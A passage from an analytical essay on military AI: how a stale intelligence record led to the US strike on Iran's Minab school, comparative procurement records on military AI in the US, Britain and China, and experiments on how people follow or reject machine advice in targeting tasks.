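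Woodcock and Dorsey also repeat a report that Grok generated 2,000 of the first 5,000 targets. That report is hard to reconcile with Emil Michael's statement that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on Claude. The total of 13,500 therefore shows how widely the military used Maven, but not how many targets software found.

### The strike and its dead

Tomahawks, cruise missiles that the US Navy fires from ships, hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., during lessons. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, counts three hits. In its account, the principal moved pupils to an interior prayer room after the first hit and called parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. Other reports count two missiles.

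Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports the lowest and most detailed count, the Minab prosecutor's final list of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported a March figure of at least 165 from Iranian officials, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites Iranian state media for the highest count, 168 children and 14 teachers. The prosecutor's count seems the best because it is late and itemised. It lists 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils, although many reports call the place a girls' school.

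### How a school stayed on the target list

The Pentagon has published no findings on how this happened. The public account comes from satellite images, which anyone can check, and from current and former officials, most of them anonymous, who spoke to news organisations.

The images are the firmest evidence. In 2013 the school building shared a compound with a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a force separate from Iran's regular army. By 2016 a barrier separated them. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and identifies a play area on Google Earth from 2017. Just Security adds that the watchtowers were gone and the walls were now blue and pink. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, mentions that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings,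 so its existence was not secret.

None of this changed the official record. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps its records of foreign military sites in the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Anonymous officials told The New York Times in March that US Central Command had taken the strike's coordinates from an agency record that still placed the school inside the base.

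The agency's rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. A former agency analyst says in a Sky documentary, which Woodcock and Dorsey cite, that many records went unreviewed for longer and that managers regarded this as acceptable. If the rule covered the Minab base, staff should have revalidated that target at least twice after the wall went up.

The Los Angeles Times reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record, and The New York Times reports that the imagery was seven years old. Imagery that old would date from about 2019, when the separate entrances and the play area had been visible for at least a year or two. Its age alone therefore can't explain the mistake, because even the old imagery could have revealed it if someone had checked whether the building was still a base.

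The Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg both reported that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and noted them in a digital tool that had no connection to the target database, though the two reports may share sources. One of CNN's anonymous sources also said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes, but that the finding never reached the database.

The most damaging claim comes from three anonymous sources, who told CNN that in the days before the war officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. They said the warnings were in the platform staff use to develop targets, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". No named witness or published document supports this yet.

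The Pentagon had also removed most of the people whose job was to look for civilians. Crootof (2026) reports in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that it hired about 166 of them after a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. Under Pete Hegseth, it then cut these positions by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to Bloomberg, whose report fits Crootof's figure. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. At an hour per target, ten people working ten-hour days could check 1,000 targets in ten days, while one person would need 100 days.

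Bloomberg reported that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, and that it did not. If the report is right, this was an error of omission. The claim comes from officials involved in the unreleased review, who may have reason to shift some of the blame to a contractor's software.

The last claim is hard to reconcile with CNN's, since staff who were waiting for a warning would be unlikely to bypass several. Both claims could be true if Maven and the target-development platform are different programs, or if the warnings concerned only a record's age. If most records on Iran were as old as the former analyst alleges, an age warning would have appeared on most targets and given staff little reason to doubt any particular one. Staff needed an alert that the record for this site contradicted newer evidence.

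### 86 seconds or 29 minutes

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers work in parallel, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing the school. *Integrated AI* reports that Chad Wahlquist, a Palantir architect, in March cited a targeting staff of 20. If 20 people had divided the 1,000 targets equally, each would have had 50 targets and about 29 minutes for each one.

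The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Time per target |
|---|---|
| One reviewer at a time, over 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers, all working for 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| 20 reviewers in two 12-hour shifts of ten | 14 minutes |
| 20 reviewers for 24 hours, with three checking each target | 10 minutes |
| 20 reviewers, working round the clock for 48 hours before the first strike | 58 minutes |

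None of these is the true review time, because planners had prepared many of the targets long before. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say the Minab base would have been a deliberate target on a list that the US has compiled over decades and military lawyers examine. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. This account of the usual procedure isn't evidence that anyone followed it at Minab. Other targets had far less preparation. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, reports that staff added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war.

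The Los Angeles Times describes an optional procedure, called target vetting, that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the paper that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it is not known whether Central Command used it.

An average also doesn't show what reviewers spend their time on. A reviewer could spend 29 minutes on the choice of warhead and the likely blast without learning that the building was a school, though a one-minute web search might have revealed it. Bloomberg reported that Maven condensed hours of building and vetting target lists into minutes. Little scrutiny was lost if most of the time saved was copying and formatting, but a good deal was lost if it included reading the file on each site. A log of which images and documents staff opened for Minab, and when, would be more useful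 than any of these averages.

### Bad records, high speed or too much trust

In the first weeks, many critics suspected that AI had picked the school. In March, Albergotti's sources rejected this, saying that people had built the target list and missed the changes, and that AI was unlikely to make such an error because it can take in far more information. In April, Crootof, a law professor, likewise blamed the Pentagon's process for selecting targets and considered AI's possible role in it secondary.

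This view has good support. Just Security notes that the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map. Jack Shanahan, a former director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, so much that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

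The claim that AI would have caught the mistake is weaker. Maven was already in use, and nobody caught the error. Software that could find a school on the internet helps only if someone has given it internet access and set it up to search.

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI brought the bad intelligence into operations at unprecedented speed and scale and left people fewer chances to verify it, though they accept that AI may not have created it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics made a similar point at a hearing in Washington in September.

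To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 2% of target records are badly out of date. A staff that handles 100 targets a day will come across two such records. If its checks catch 80% of them, it will strike a wrong site about once every two or three days. A staff that handles 1,000 targets a day will come across 20. If it checks them in such a hurry that it catches only 20%, it will strike 16 wrong sites a day. That is 40 times as many wrong strikes for 10 times as many targets, even though the records are no worse.

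The argument depends on the checks having weakened, and the public evidence for that is second-hand. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that people remained in the loop and that their judgement was central to targeting. Commanders, rather than the software, may also have set the pace. Bloomberg reported an order in late February for an extensive assault. Maven may have made it possible for the available staff to plan 1,000 strikes for one day, but commanders chose to launch them all that day instead of leaving the poorly documented sites for later.

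Bloomberg's account, that staff relied too heavily on Maven, would better explain why the checks failed, and it is compatible with the other two explanations. The error began with the stale record, and an accurate one would have prevented the strike. But armies will always have some stale records, so an explanation must also cover why so many reviews missed this one. Haste and misplaced trust in the software are both plausible reasons, but so far the evidence for them is much weaker than for the stale record, which anyone can compare with a satellite image.

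The explanations lead to different fixes. Replacing MIDB would correct the records but would not stop staff from trusting a wrong entry in the new database. Slowing the campaign would leave more time for checks, but reviewers had already missed the school in years when there was no hurry.

### Palantir's new check

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The records do belong to the Defense Intelligence Agency. But if some officers expected Maven to warn them of such deficiencies and Palantir did not consider that its job, nobody was doing that part of the checking.

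After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target" and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. These additions show that such a check was feasible, at least by later in 2026. Erfan treats them as an admission that the gap existed, but a company may improve a product after an accident that the product didn't cause.

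The software could have saved the school only if it compared the MIDB entry with an outside source, such as current imagery, the 2019 note or a public map. If it reread only the entry, it would find a consistent description of a naval base. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services like Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. A person would have to resolve each conflict because public maps can be wrong too, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. But a false label on a barracks would usually only delay the attacker, which is less serious than killing people in a school that the check missed.

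The new functions could also worsen the problem of trust. Officers who expected Maven to catch outdated records in February were mistaken about what it did. They would now have better grounds to expect this, and less reason to check the records themselves. If 20 of 1,000 targets had outdated records and the software found 18, the other two would be among the targets that staff now regarded as safe. Palantir has made civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), but no figures on what the new check catches or misses appear to be public.

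### What the people at Central Command could have done

The first condition of control is independent information, and in the Minab case there was an unusual amount of it. Anyone with an internet connection could have checked whether there was a school in that part of Minab, whereas an officer in Gaza reviewing a name flagged by Lavender had little to compare the score with. According to the Oman Observer, intelligence officers were supposed to check older agency data against newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

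The information never reached the people who approved the target. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the agency's stale classification would not have exposed the mistake. A lawyer asked whether a naval base is a lawful target would correctly say yes. Several reviewers could each have confirmed the same wrong entry, and their approvals would have looked like independent checks.

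Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human in the loop are presumably thinking of someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. Petrov faced an extraordinary alarm, which gave him a reason to stop and think, whereas the Minab target was an ordinary building on the edge of a known base, one of a thousand that day.

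There had been ten years to correct the record. The building could not move, so commanders had more time to decide than a Patriot crew with one minute to respond to incoming missiles. They could have postponed strikes on every fixed target whose record had expired. Delay would have had a military disadvantage, because ships can leave a naval base once a war begins, but that did not apply to a building that held no ships.

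Before launch, someone could have stopped the strike simply by removing a set of coordinates from the list. It is less clear what anyone could have done after the first missile hit. Just Security asks whether the crew had programmed the later missiles in advance or whether somebody could have reassessed them. If the pupils had already moved to the prayer room, even a few minutes' pause might have saved many of them, provided that someone was watching the building and had realised it was a school.

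The last condition, enough staff with the authority to use the controls, was the furthest from being met. One person remained on the command's civilian-harm team, and if CNN's sources are right, officials could dismiss a warning to re-verify a target. A stronger design would take a target off the list automatically when its record expires, and put it back only after a named analyst has checked a current image. If officers in a hurry did nothing, an old target would then come off the list instead of staying on it.

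The warnings also matter to the legal argument. In September, according to Crust News, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, and that leaving the school's record uncorrected was worse than negligent. The State Department rejected the report as not credible. Just Security had argued earlier that an error from stale records falls well short of the intent a war crime requires, as long as nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. If officials bypassed warnings that the record was old, they would look more reckless, but that alone would not show they knew the building had become a school.

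### Checking the results

People approved the Minab strike, so a rule that a human must decide would not have prevented it. There is a good case for focusing less on who decides and more on whether anyone examines the results and corrects the next decision. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. It also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell, and nobody could have learned either fact by watching officers approve strikes.

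Such a check need not take long. Suppose, again, that 2% of the 1,000 sites from the first day had badly outdated records. If analysts compared a random 100 of them with current images and public maps, they would have almost a 90% chance of finding at least one wrong site. At the same error rate, about 250 of the roughly 12,500 strikes still to come would have hit the wrong place. The check comes too late for people at sites already struck, so it can't replace verification before a strike.

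A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the missiles had hit the Minab school site, and one of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. President Trump publicly blamed Iran, although Iran has no Tomahawk missiles. By June he was saying that "mistakes are made" in war.

The formal inquiry then slowed. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report on KEYT. On 19 May, the head of the command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the report's release in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections.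 Crust News and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) both relayed the story. The elections have passed, and the report still does not appear to be public.

One official told CNN that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That could justify spending months on a full history, but it is a poor reason to hold back practical findings, such as which database was out of date and which warnings staff had bypassed, because other commands may use the same records. CNN also reported in July that the Pentagon had never ordered the standard intelligence review of the strike.

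Hudson points out that no rule requires the military to pause, submit to an independent audit and account publicly after grave civilian harm. Commanders would object that a general pause gives the enemy time to recover, which is a serious concern in the first week of a war. A narrower rule could suspend only strikes on fixed sites whose records have expired, leaving crews free to attack a launcher they can see. Under such a rule, analysts would have rechecked the other old entries on the Iran list on 1 March, before the next day's missile strikes. It isn't publicly known whether Central Command did this on its own initiative.

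## What purchase records show about the order in the United States, Britain and China

Journalists and investigators look most closely at the uses of AI that kill people. A program that predicts when a gearbox will fail gets little coverage, even if an air force has relied on it for years. Evidence from Gaza, Ukraine and Iran alone could therefore make it seem that militaries handed targeting to AI earlier or more often than they did.

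Purchase records probably have the opposite bias, since armed forces are more willing to publish a contract for warehouse software than one for a secret targeting system. A pattern that appears in both kinds of evidence is more believable than one that appears in only one.

### Britain's 26 programmes

The campaign group Drone Wars UK (2026) lists, in alphabetical order, 26 programmes through which the British Ministry of Defence is bringing AI into warfighting. If they are grouped by described purpose, eight collect or analyse intelligence, and eight help people command, plan or match weapons to targets. Five concern uncrewed vehicles or combat aircraft, one trains software to defend computer networks, one is a series of trials, and three have no public details. Some programmes could fit in a different group. For example, Charybdis, an uncrewed system for watching submarines, counts here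 as a vehicle but could count as intelligence.

These shares don't show what came first. The notes on each programme's current state are better evidence, and they suggest that five of the 26 are in use or have been:

- SPOTTER detects objects in satellite photographs.
- SQUINTER does the same with satellite radar images.
- Sapient combines data from many sensors, mostly to detect drones.
- NEXUS gives different units a shared picture of the battlefield.
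- SyCOIEA evaluates threats to a warship and helps its crew assign weapons to them.

Three of the five sort sensor data, as Maven did at first. SyCOIEA goes further by helping to assign weapons, but it works in ship defence, where navies automated early. None of the five vehicle programmes is listed as in use.

The list is small and selective, and it leaves out logistics and maintenance. The ministry once counted "over 200 AI-related R&D programmes", according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD AI projects list shows UK is developing technology*, so the 26 may be an eighth of the total or less. The group also keeps a list of 20 drone programmes, *A Summary of current drone warfare development programmes* (2025), at least two of which are also among the 26. Counting the other 18 as vehicles would raise the vehicle share from about a fifth to about half, though some of them may involve no AI.

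### China's tenders and contracts

The Chinese evidence comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. The paper does not count the requests by task, because some are too vague and others cover several tasks. But it observes that most of the targeting requests were for finding, fixing and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. Maven and Ukraine's Avengers also began with the early steps of the kill chain.

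The study largely sets aside robots and vehicles, so it can't show whether the army wanted those more than intelligence software. It does report that the Chinese military sees decision-support systems partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officers, a motive for delegation that is absent from the other cases. This could weaken human control, because an officer whose judgement the army distrusts may find it hard to overrule software bought to improve on that judgement.

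The army may not buy everything it requests. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 contracts that the army awarded in the same two years, but classifies them by supplier. The latest breakdown by function is in *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), which began with 18,354 public equipment contracts from April to November 2020. Searching the titles for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", left 523. Removing irrelevant ones, such as ordinary factory machinery, left 343, or 1.9% of the total.

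Here are their results beside the British programmes:

| Function | China, 343 contracts, 2020 | Britain, 26 programmes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, including their navigation | 121 (35%) | 5 (19%) |
| Intelligence and surveillance | 63 (18%) | 8 (31%) |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 (11%) | Outside the list |
| Cyber, information and electronic warfare | 29 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| Simulation and training | 22 (6%) | None listed |
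| Command, planning and weapon assignment | 15 (4%) | 8 (31%) |
| Automatic target recognition | 14 (4%) | Not listed separately |
| Other or unknown | 41 (12%) | 4 (15%) |

The vehicle share overstates how much the Chinese army had delegated to AI. Most of these contracts were for aircraft, and Fedasiuk and colleagues found it difficult to tell remotely piloted ones from autonomous ones. Others were for parts, such as communications for a swarm or a collision-avoidance system, which takes over some of the pilot's flying but not the choice of what to attack.

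There were 38 contracts for maintenance and logistics, compared with 14 for target recognition. Much of the target recognition work was still at the research stage. The maintenance contracts included software that detects signs of a fault from the sounds machines make, and the logistics contracts included an "intelligent" system for buying bullets.

The gap between China's 4% for command and Britain's 31% is less informative than it looks, because the Chinese figure counts purchases, most of them small, while the British figure counts whole programmes six years later. Fedasiuk and colleagues also think the most important Chinese command projects are probably secret.

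The totals depend heavily on what researchers include. In a later comparison, CSET counted 119 Chinese AI contracts for the same months of 2020, about a third of the earlier total, and 300 American ones. Even so, vehicles and intelligence tools were prominent in both countries, and neither appeared to be buying much AI for command.

### What the Pentagon doesn't count

American civilian agencies must report how they use AI. Fifty-six agencies listed 3,611 uses for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Pentagon is exempt, as the Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) confirms.

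The Pentagon produced its own inventory of AI projects in April 2021, after Congress asked for one. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reports that the inventory had 685 projects: 232 in the Army, 215 in the Navy, 80 in the Air Force and Space Force, 33 in the Marine Corps and 125 elsewhere. About 88% were funded from research and development budgets. But the Pentagon could not say what each project was for or how much it spent on AI, so nobody can calculate shares for logistics, intelligence or weapons.

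The inventory also omitted classified projects and everything funded from the operations and maintenance account. That account pays for current operations, equipment upkeep and civilian salaries, and probably for things like a repair depot's scheduling software, so the inventory may have missed many of the Pentagon's most routine uses of AI. GAO has since accepted that the department has a plan for a fuller inventory, but no public breakdown by function appears to have followed.

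GAO reported that AI work for warfighting focused mainly on recognising targets, recommending actions to commanders and making uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. Most of it was still in development. For example, the Air Force took 35 days to build Artuu, software that looked for enemy launchers from a U-2 spy plane in a simulated mission in December 2020. Officials said it would need much more training before it could do this in real conditions. Maven's software was among the few warfighting tools already in operation.

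Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which received $225.9 million in 2026. The request is about 240 times as large, but only $1 billion of it is in the base budget. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the acting comptroller described $53.6 billion of the request as being for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics". That money has to cover airframes, the software that steers them and the delivery of supplies under attack, and the share for AI is unknown.

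The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* finds that the AI the US military uses today consists mostly of narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Vehicles may dominate the budget partly because aircraft and boats cost far more than software that labels pictures, and partly because a budget request covers planned purchases rather than systems already in use.

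### Maintenance, paperwork and vehicles

In both the purchase records and the cases, AI for sorting and interpreting sensor data is prominent in all three countries, and was among the first kinds to enter use in Britain and the United States. This finding is probably true, because news reports and contracts are biased in different ways and still agree on it.

Maintenance fits less well into an order based on the famous cases. The Chinese army was buying AI for repairs and supplies in 2020, before the wars that made military AI well known. GAO's example of the oldest kind of AI, in which experts write out the rules, is software that diagnoses faults in aircraft. GAO doesn't date that software, so we can't be sure that maintenance came before targeting. But maintenance was clearly not an afterthought, even though it drew very little attention.

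Office paperwork was handed to AI late, even though a mistake in a memo rarely kills anyone. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that 80,000 of its personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025, more than eight years after Maven began. By June 2026 the number was 1.5 million, Fortune (2026) reports. Paperwork presumably came late because older software couldn't write a usable memo. Once language models could, they spread to far more people than Maven has reached. Fortune adds that it is still unclear whether the work they produce is any good.

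Autonomous vehicles were also a bigger early priority than one would guess from the war in Ukraine. China's 121 contracts for them date from three years before Russia's Lancet drones began locking onto targets by themselves. Armies evidently wanted machines that could steer themselves years before they trusted machines with the last part of an attack.

Secrecy makes some of these comparisons doubtful. About one in eight of the Chinese equipment awards in CSET's records was classified, and the largest projects may be missing from the records entirely. If targeting and command contracts are classified more often than maintenance contracts, maintenance's real lead is smaller than the count of 38 to 14 suggests.

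### ASGARD and the Digital Targeting Web

A contract is also weak evidence that soldiers use what their army has bought. In 2023 Britain tested Hydra, software that recognises enemy vehicles in drone video, but little has been heard of it since. Even an expensive system in daily use may not take any decision away from a person.

Britain's largest targeting project shows that the amount spent on a system is only loosely related to the authority it is given. The Digital Targeting Web is meant to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services by 2027. The government has committed £1.8 billion to it until 2030, within a four-year defence plan of £298 billion, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). The government expects to spend another £17 billion on the web and the ministry's wider digital systems between 2030 and 2035. General Sir Richard Barrons,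 who helped write Britain's defence review, told a parliamentary committee that the web is "the architecture of command and control now", and that it would rank targets and allocate them to weapons.

The army's part of the web is ASGARD. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop its software over four years, for what the tender calls the "Decide" part of targeting. The work comes in five lots:

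1. combining and checking data;
2. automated workflows and ready-trained models;
3. platforms for running applications;
4. computing on drones and other equipment near the front;
5. training and technical advice.

Someone counting contracts could reasonably file most of these under data processing, although their common purpose is to help decide what to strike.

The army tested an early version in Estonia in May 2025. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* reports that software from the company Helsing identified targets, which then went to a system called PRIISM for legal review, an estimate of civilian harm and the choice of weapon. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, said a process that might once have taken hours or days now took seconds or minutes. Public accounts don't make clear how much of the legal review a person carried out, or how long it took. If the whole process takes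 only seconds, a lawyer can't do much more than confirm what is on the screen.

For now, a person has to approve each attack. But The i Paper reported that ASGARD can technically run without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule out allowing this if ethical and legal considerations changed. The change might require no new equipment or contract, so purchase records might not show that the army had handed over the most important decision in the chain.

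## Experiments on people who check a machine's advice

ASGARD still requires human approval, which protects civilians only if the person giving it can spot a bad recommendation. Wars provide poor evidence of how often people spot bad recommendations, because armies rarely publish the mistakes their staff caught. In an experiment, researchers choose in advance which advice will be wrong and count how many people follow it.

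These experiments can also count how often people make the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. Reducing one error may increase the other, because people who become more suspicious of a machine may reject its good advice along with the bad.

### Cadets and civilians

The most direct military test is the 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet played ten rounds, most of which went like this:

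1. The cadet had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft, then gave a first answer.
2. An adviser called the aircraft friendly or hostile. The screen described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.
3. The cadet kept the first answer or changed it.

The comparison group was 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from a 2022 run of the same experiment, which Horowitz and Kahn describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). These are the results for the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture:

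| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| Kept their answer when the advice was right, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures of 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and experience with it. Their margins of error, 4 to 12% for cadets and 15 to 21% for civilians, don't overlap. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower than the civilians'.

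The reason for the gap is less clear. The civilians scored 52% in practice, little better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the test three years before the cadets, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

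Kahn and colleagues treat the last row of the table as algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups rejected right advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. But the figure appears to include people whose first answer was already right. A rough estimate for the cadets assumes that the advice was right in half of their 516 rounds, or 258, and that their first answers were as accurate as they were during practice. The cadets kept their answer in 229 of the 258 rounds and were already right in about 199, so they turned down advice they needed in only about 30, or 6% of all their rounds. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 19%. This suggests that the cadets may have been better than the civilians at accepting good advice as well as at refusing bad advice.

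### A little experience with AI

The full survey by Horowitz and Kahn covered 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The researchers scored each person on knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with middle scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

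If experience causes this pattern, a one-day introduction to AI could leave an officer more dependent on it than no training would. The survey can't show whether experience is the cause, because the researchers measured people's experience and did not assign it. The survey also had few experts at the top of the scale, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions perfectly.

Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Among people who had done badly in practice and had little AI background, about half of the switches between a right and a wrong answer went from wrong to right, no better than chance. Among those who had done badly but had the most AI background, nearly 70% did. Experience with AI may therefore help people judge when to take advice, which matters more than how often they take it.

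### Believing one's own eyes

Other experiments have produced results that seem to conflict. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied very heavily on a machine's advice. In the first experiment, 135 people watched eight images flash past in about five seconds, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, which had told them it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%.

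An Australian experiment found that labels like those from a computer vision system had almost no effect on how often trainee officers correctly decided whether to shoot. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and others had 81 trainees play a gunner who protects colleagues with a remote-controlled weapon. In each 20-second clip, a stranger approached and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones and others had none. In clear footage of one scene, trainees decided correctly 79% of the time with correct labels, 76% with wrong ones and 78% with none. The labels made no statistically significant difference in any version of the test.

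The results probably conflict because the participants differed in how well they could see for themselves. The Australian trainees had 20 seconds of video and were confident in what they saw, while Holbrook's participants had to remember something they had seen for less than a second. Those who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. A Ukrainian operator who checks a label against clear drone video is in a similar position to the trainees. An officer in Gaza with a name and a score had even less information to judge from than Holbrook's participants.

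People can also do harm by trusting a machine too little and their own eyes too much. In the Australian scene, the stranger sometimes carried an oddly shaped camera instead of a rifle. When the stranger wore military clothing and the footage was clear, the researchers' model estimated a 94% chance of a right decision with the rifle and 32% with the camera. The right decision about the camera was to hold fire, so most trainees evidently shot the person carrying it, and correct labels did not detectably help. But the trainees had some reason to ignore the labels, which were wrong in as many scenarios as they were right. The researchers had also warned them about errors, according to Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*

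The largest military study also points to aversion. *Black Box Warfare*, by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

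As Shereshevsky describes it, though, the study measured willingness to approve strikes, not whether people caught mistakes. Suppose officers approved 70% of the strikes recommended by people and 60% of those recommended by software. They would count as averse to the algorithm even if the strikes they approved included all of the software's errors.

The study also doesn't refute the Israeli officers who described 20-second reviews in Gaza, because those officers blamed permission and pressure from above. Kahn and colleagues, who think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, place the fault with the organisation when an army's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A test of individual bias won't detect that fault.

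### Watching, tiredness and haste

The cadets and Holbrook's participants gave their own answers before seeing the machine's. In much military software, the machine goes first, doing the work while a person watches. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an early study of how this affects people. *Beyond Killer Robots* cites it among the evidence that people who monitor automation become less aware of the situation and find it harder to intervene.

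A sailor who plots ships by hand will remember that one of them changed course five minutes ago. A sailor who watches a finished plot sees the same symbols but may not know their history, and then has to work it out when something goes wrong. The Patriot crews of 2003 had about a minute to do that. The cadet study doesn't measure this loss of knowledge, because each picture was new and there were no earlier events to remember.

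*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 active-duty US personnel stayed awake for more than 24 hours. All had formal training in searching sonar images of the sea floor for threats. They searched once without help while alert, then three times with software that highlighted possible threats but missed some and raised false alarms. As they grew tired, their accuracy with the software held steady, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less.

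Operators in this job report how confident they are, and commanders use those reports to decide what to send to confirm or destroy an object. A tired crew could find as many mines as before but send divers to the wrong ones. The study can't show whether the software helped tired operators stay accurate, because none of them searched without it while tired.

People rely on a machine more when they are rushed, although this may not be a mistake. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from face-recognition software. They followed the software most when they had the least time, which was also when it improved their results most. They were not significantly more likely to accept its errors under time pressure, but it made too few errors for a firm conclusion. However much time they had,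 people working with the software were less accurate than the software alone.

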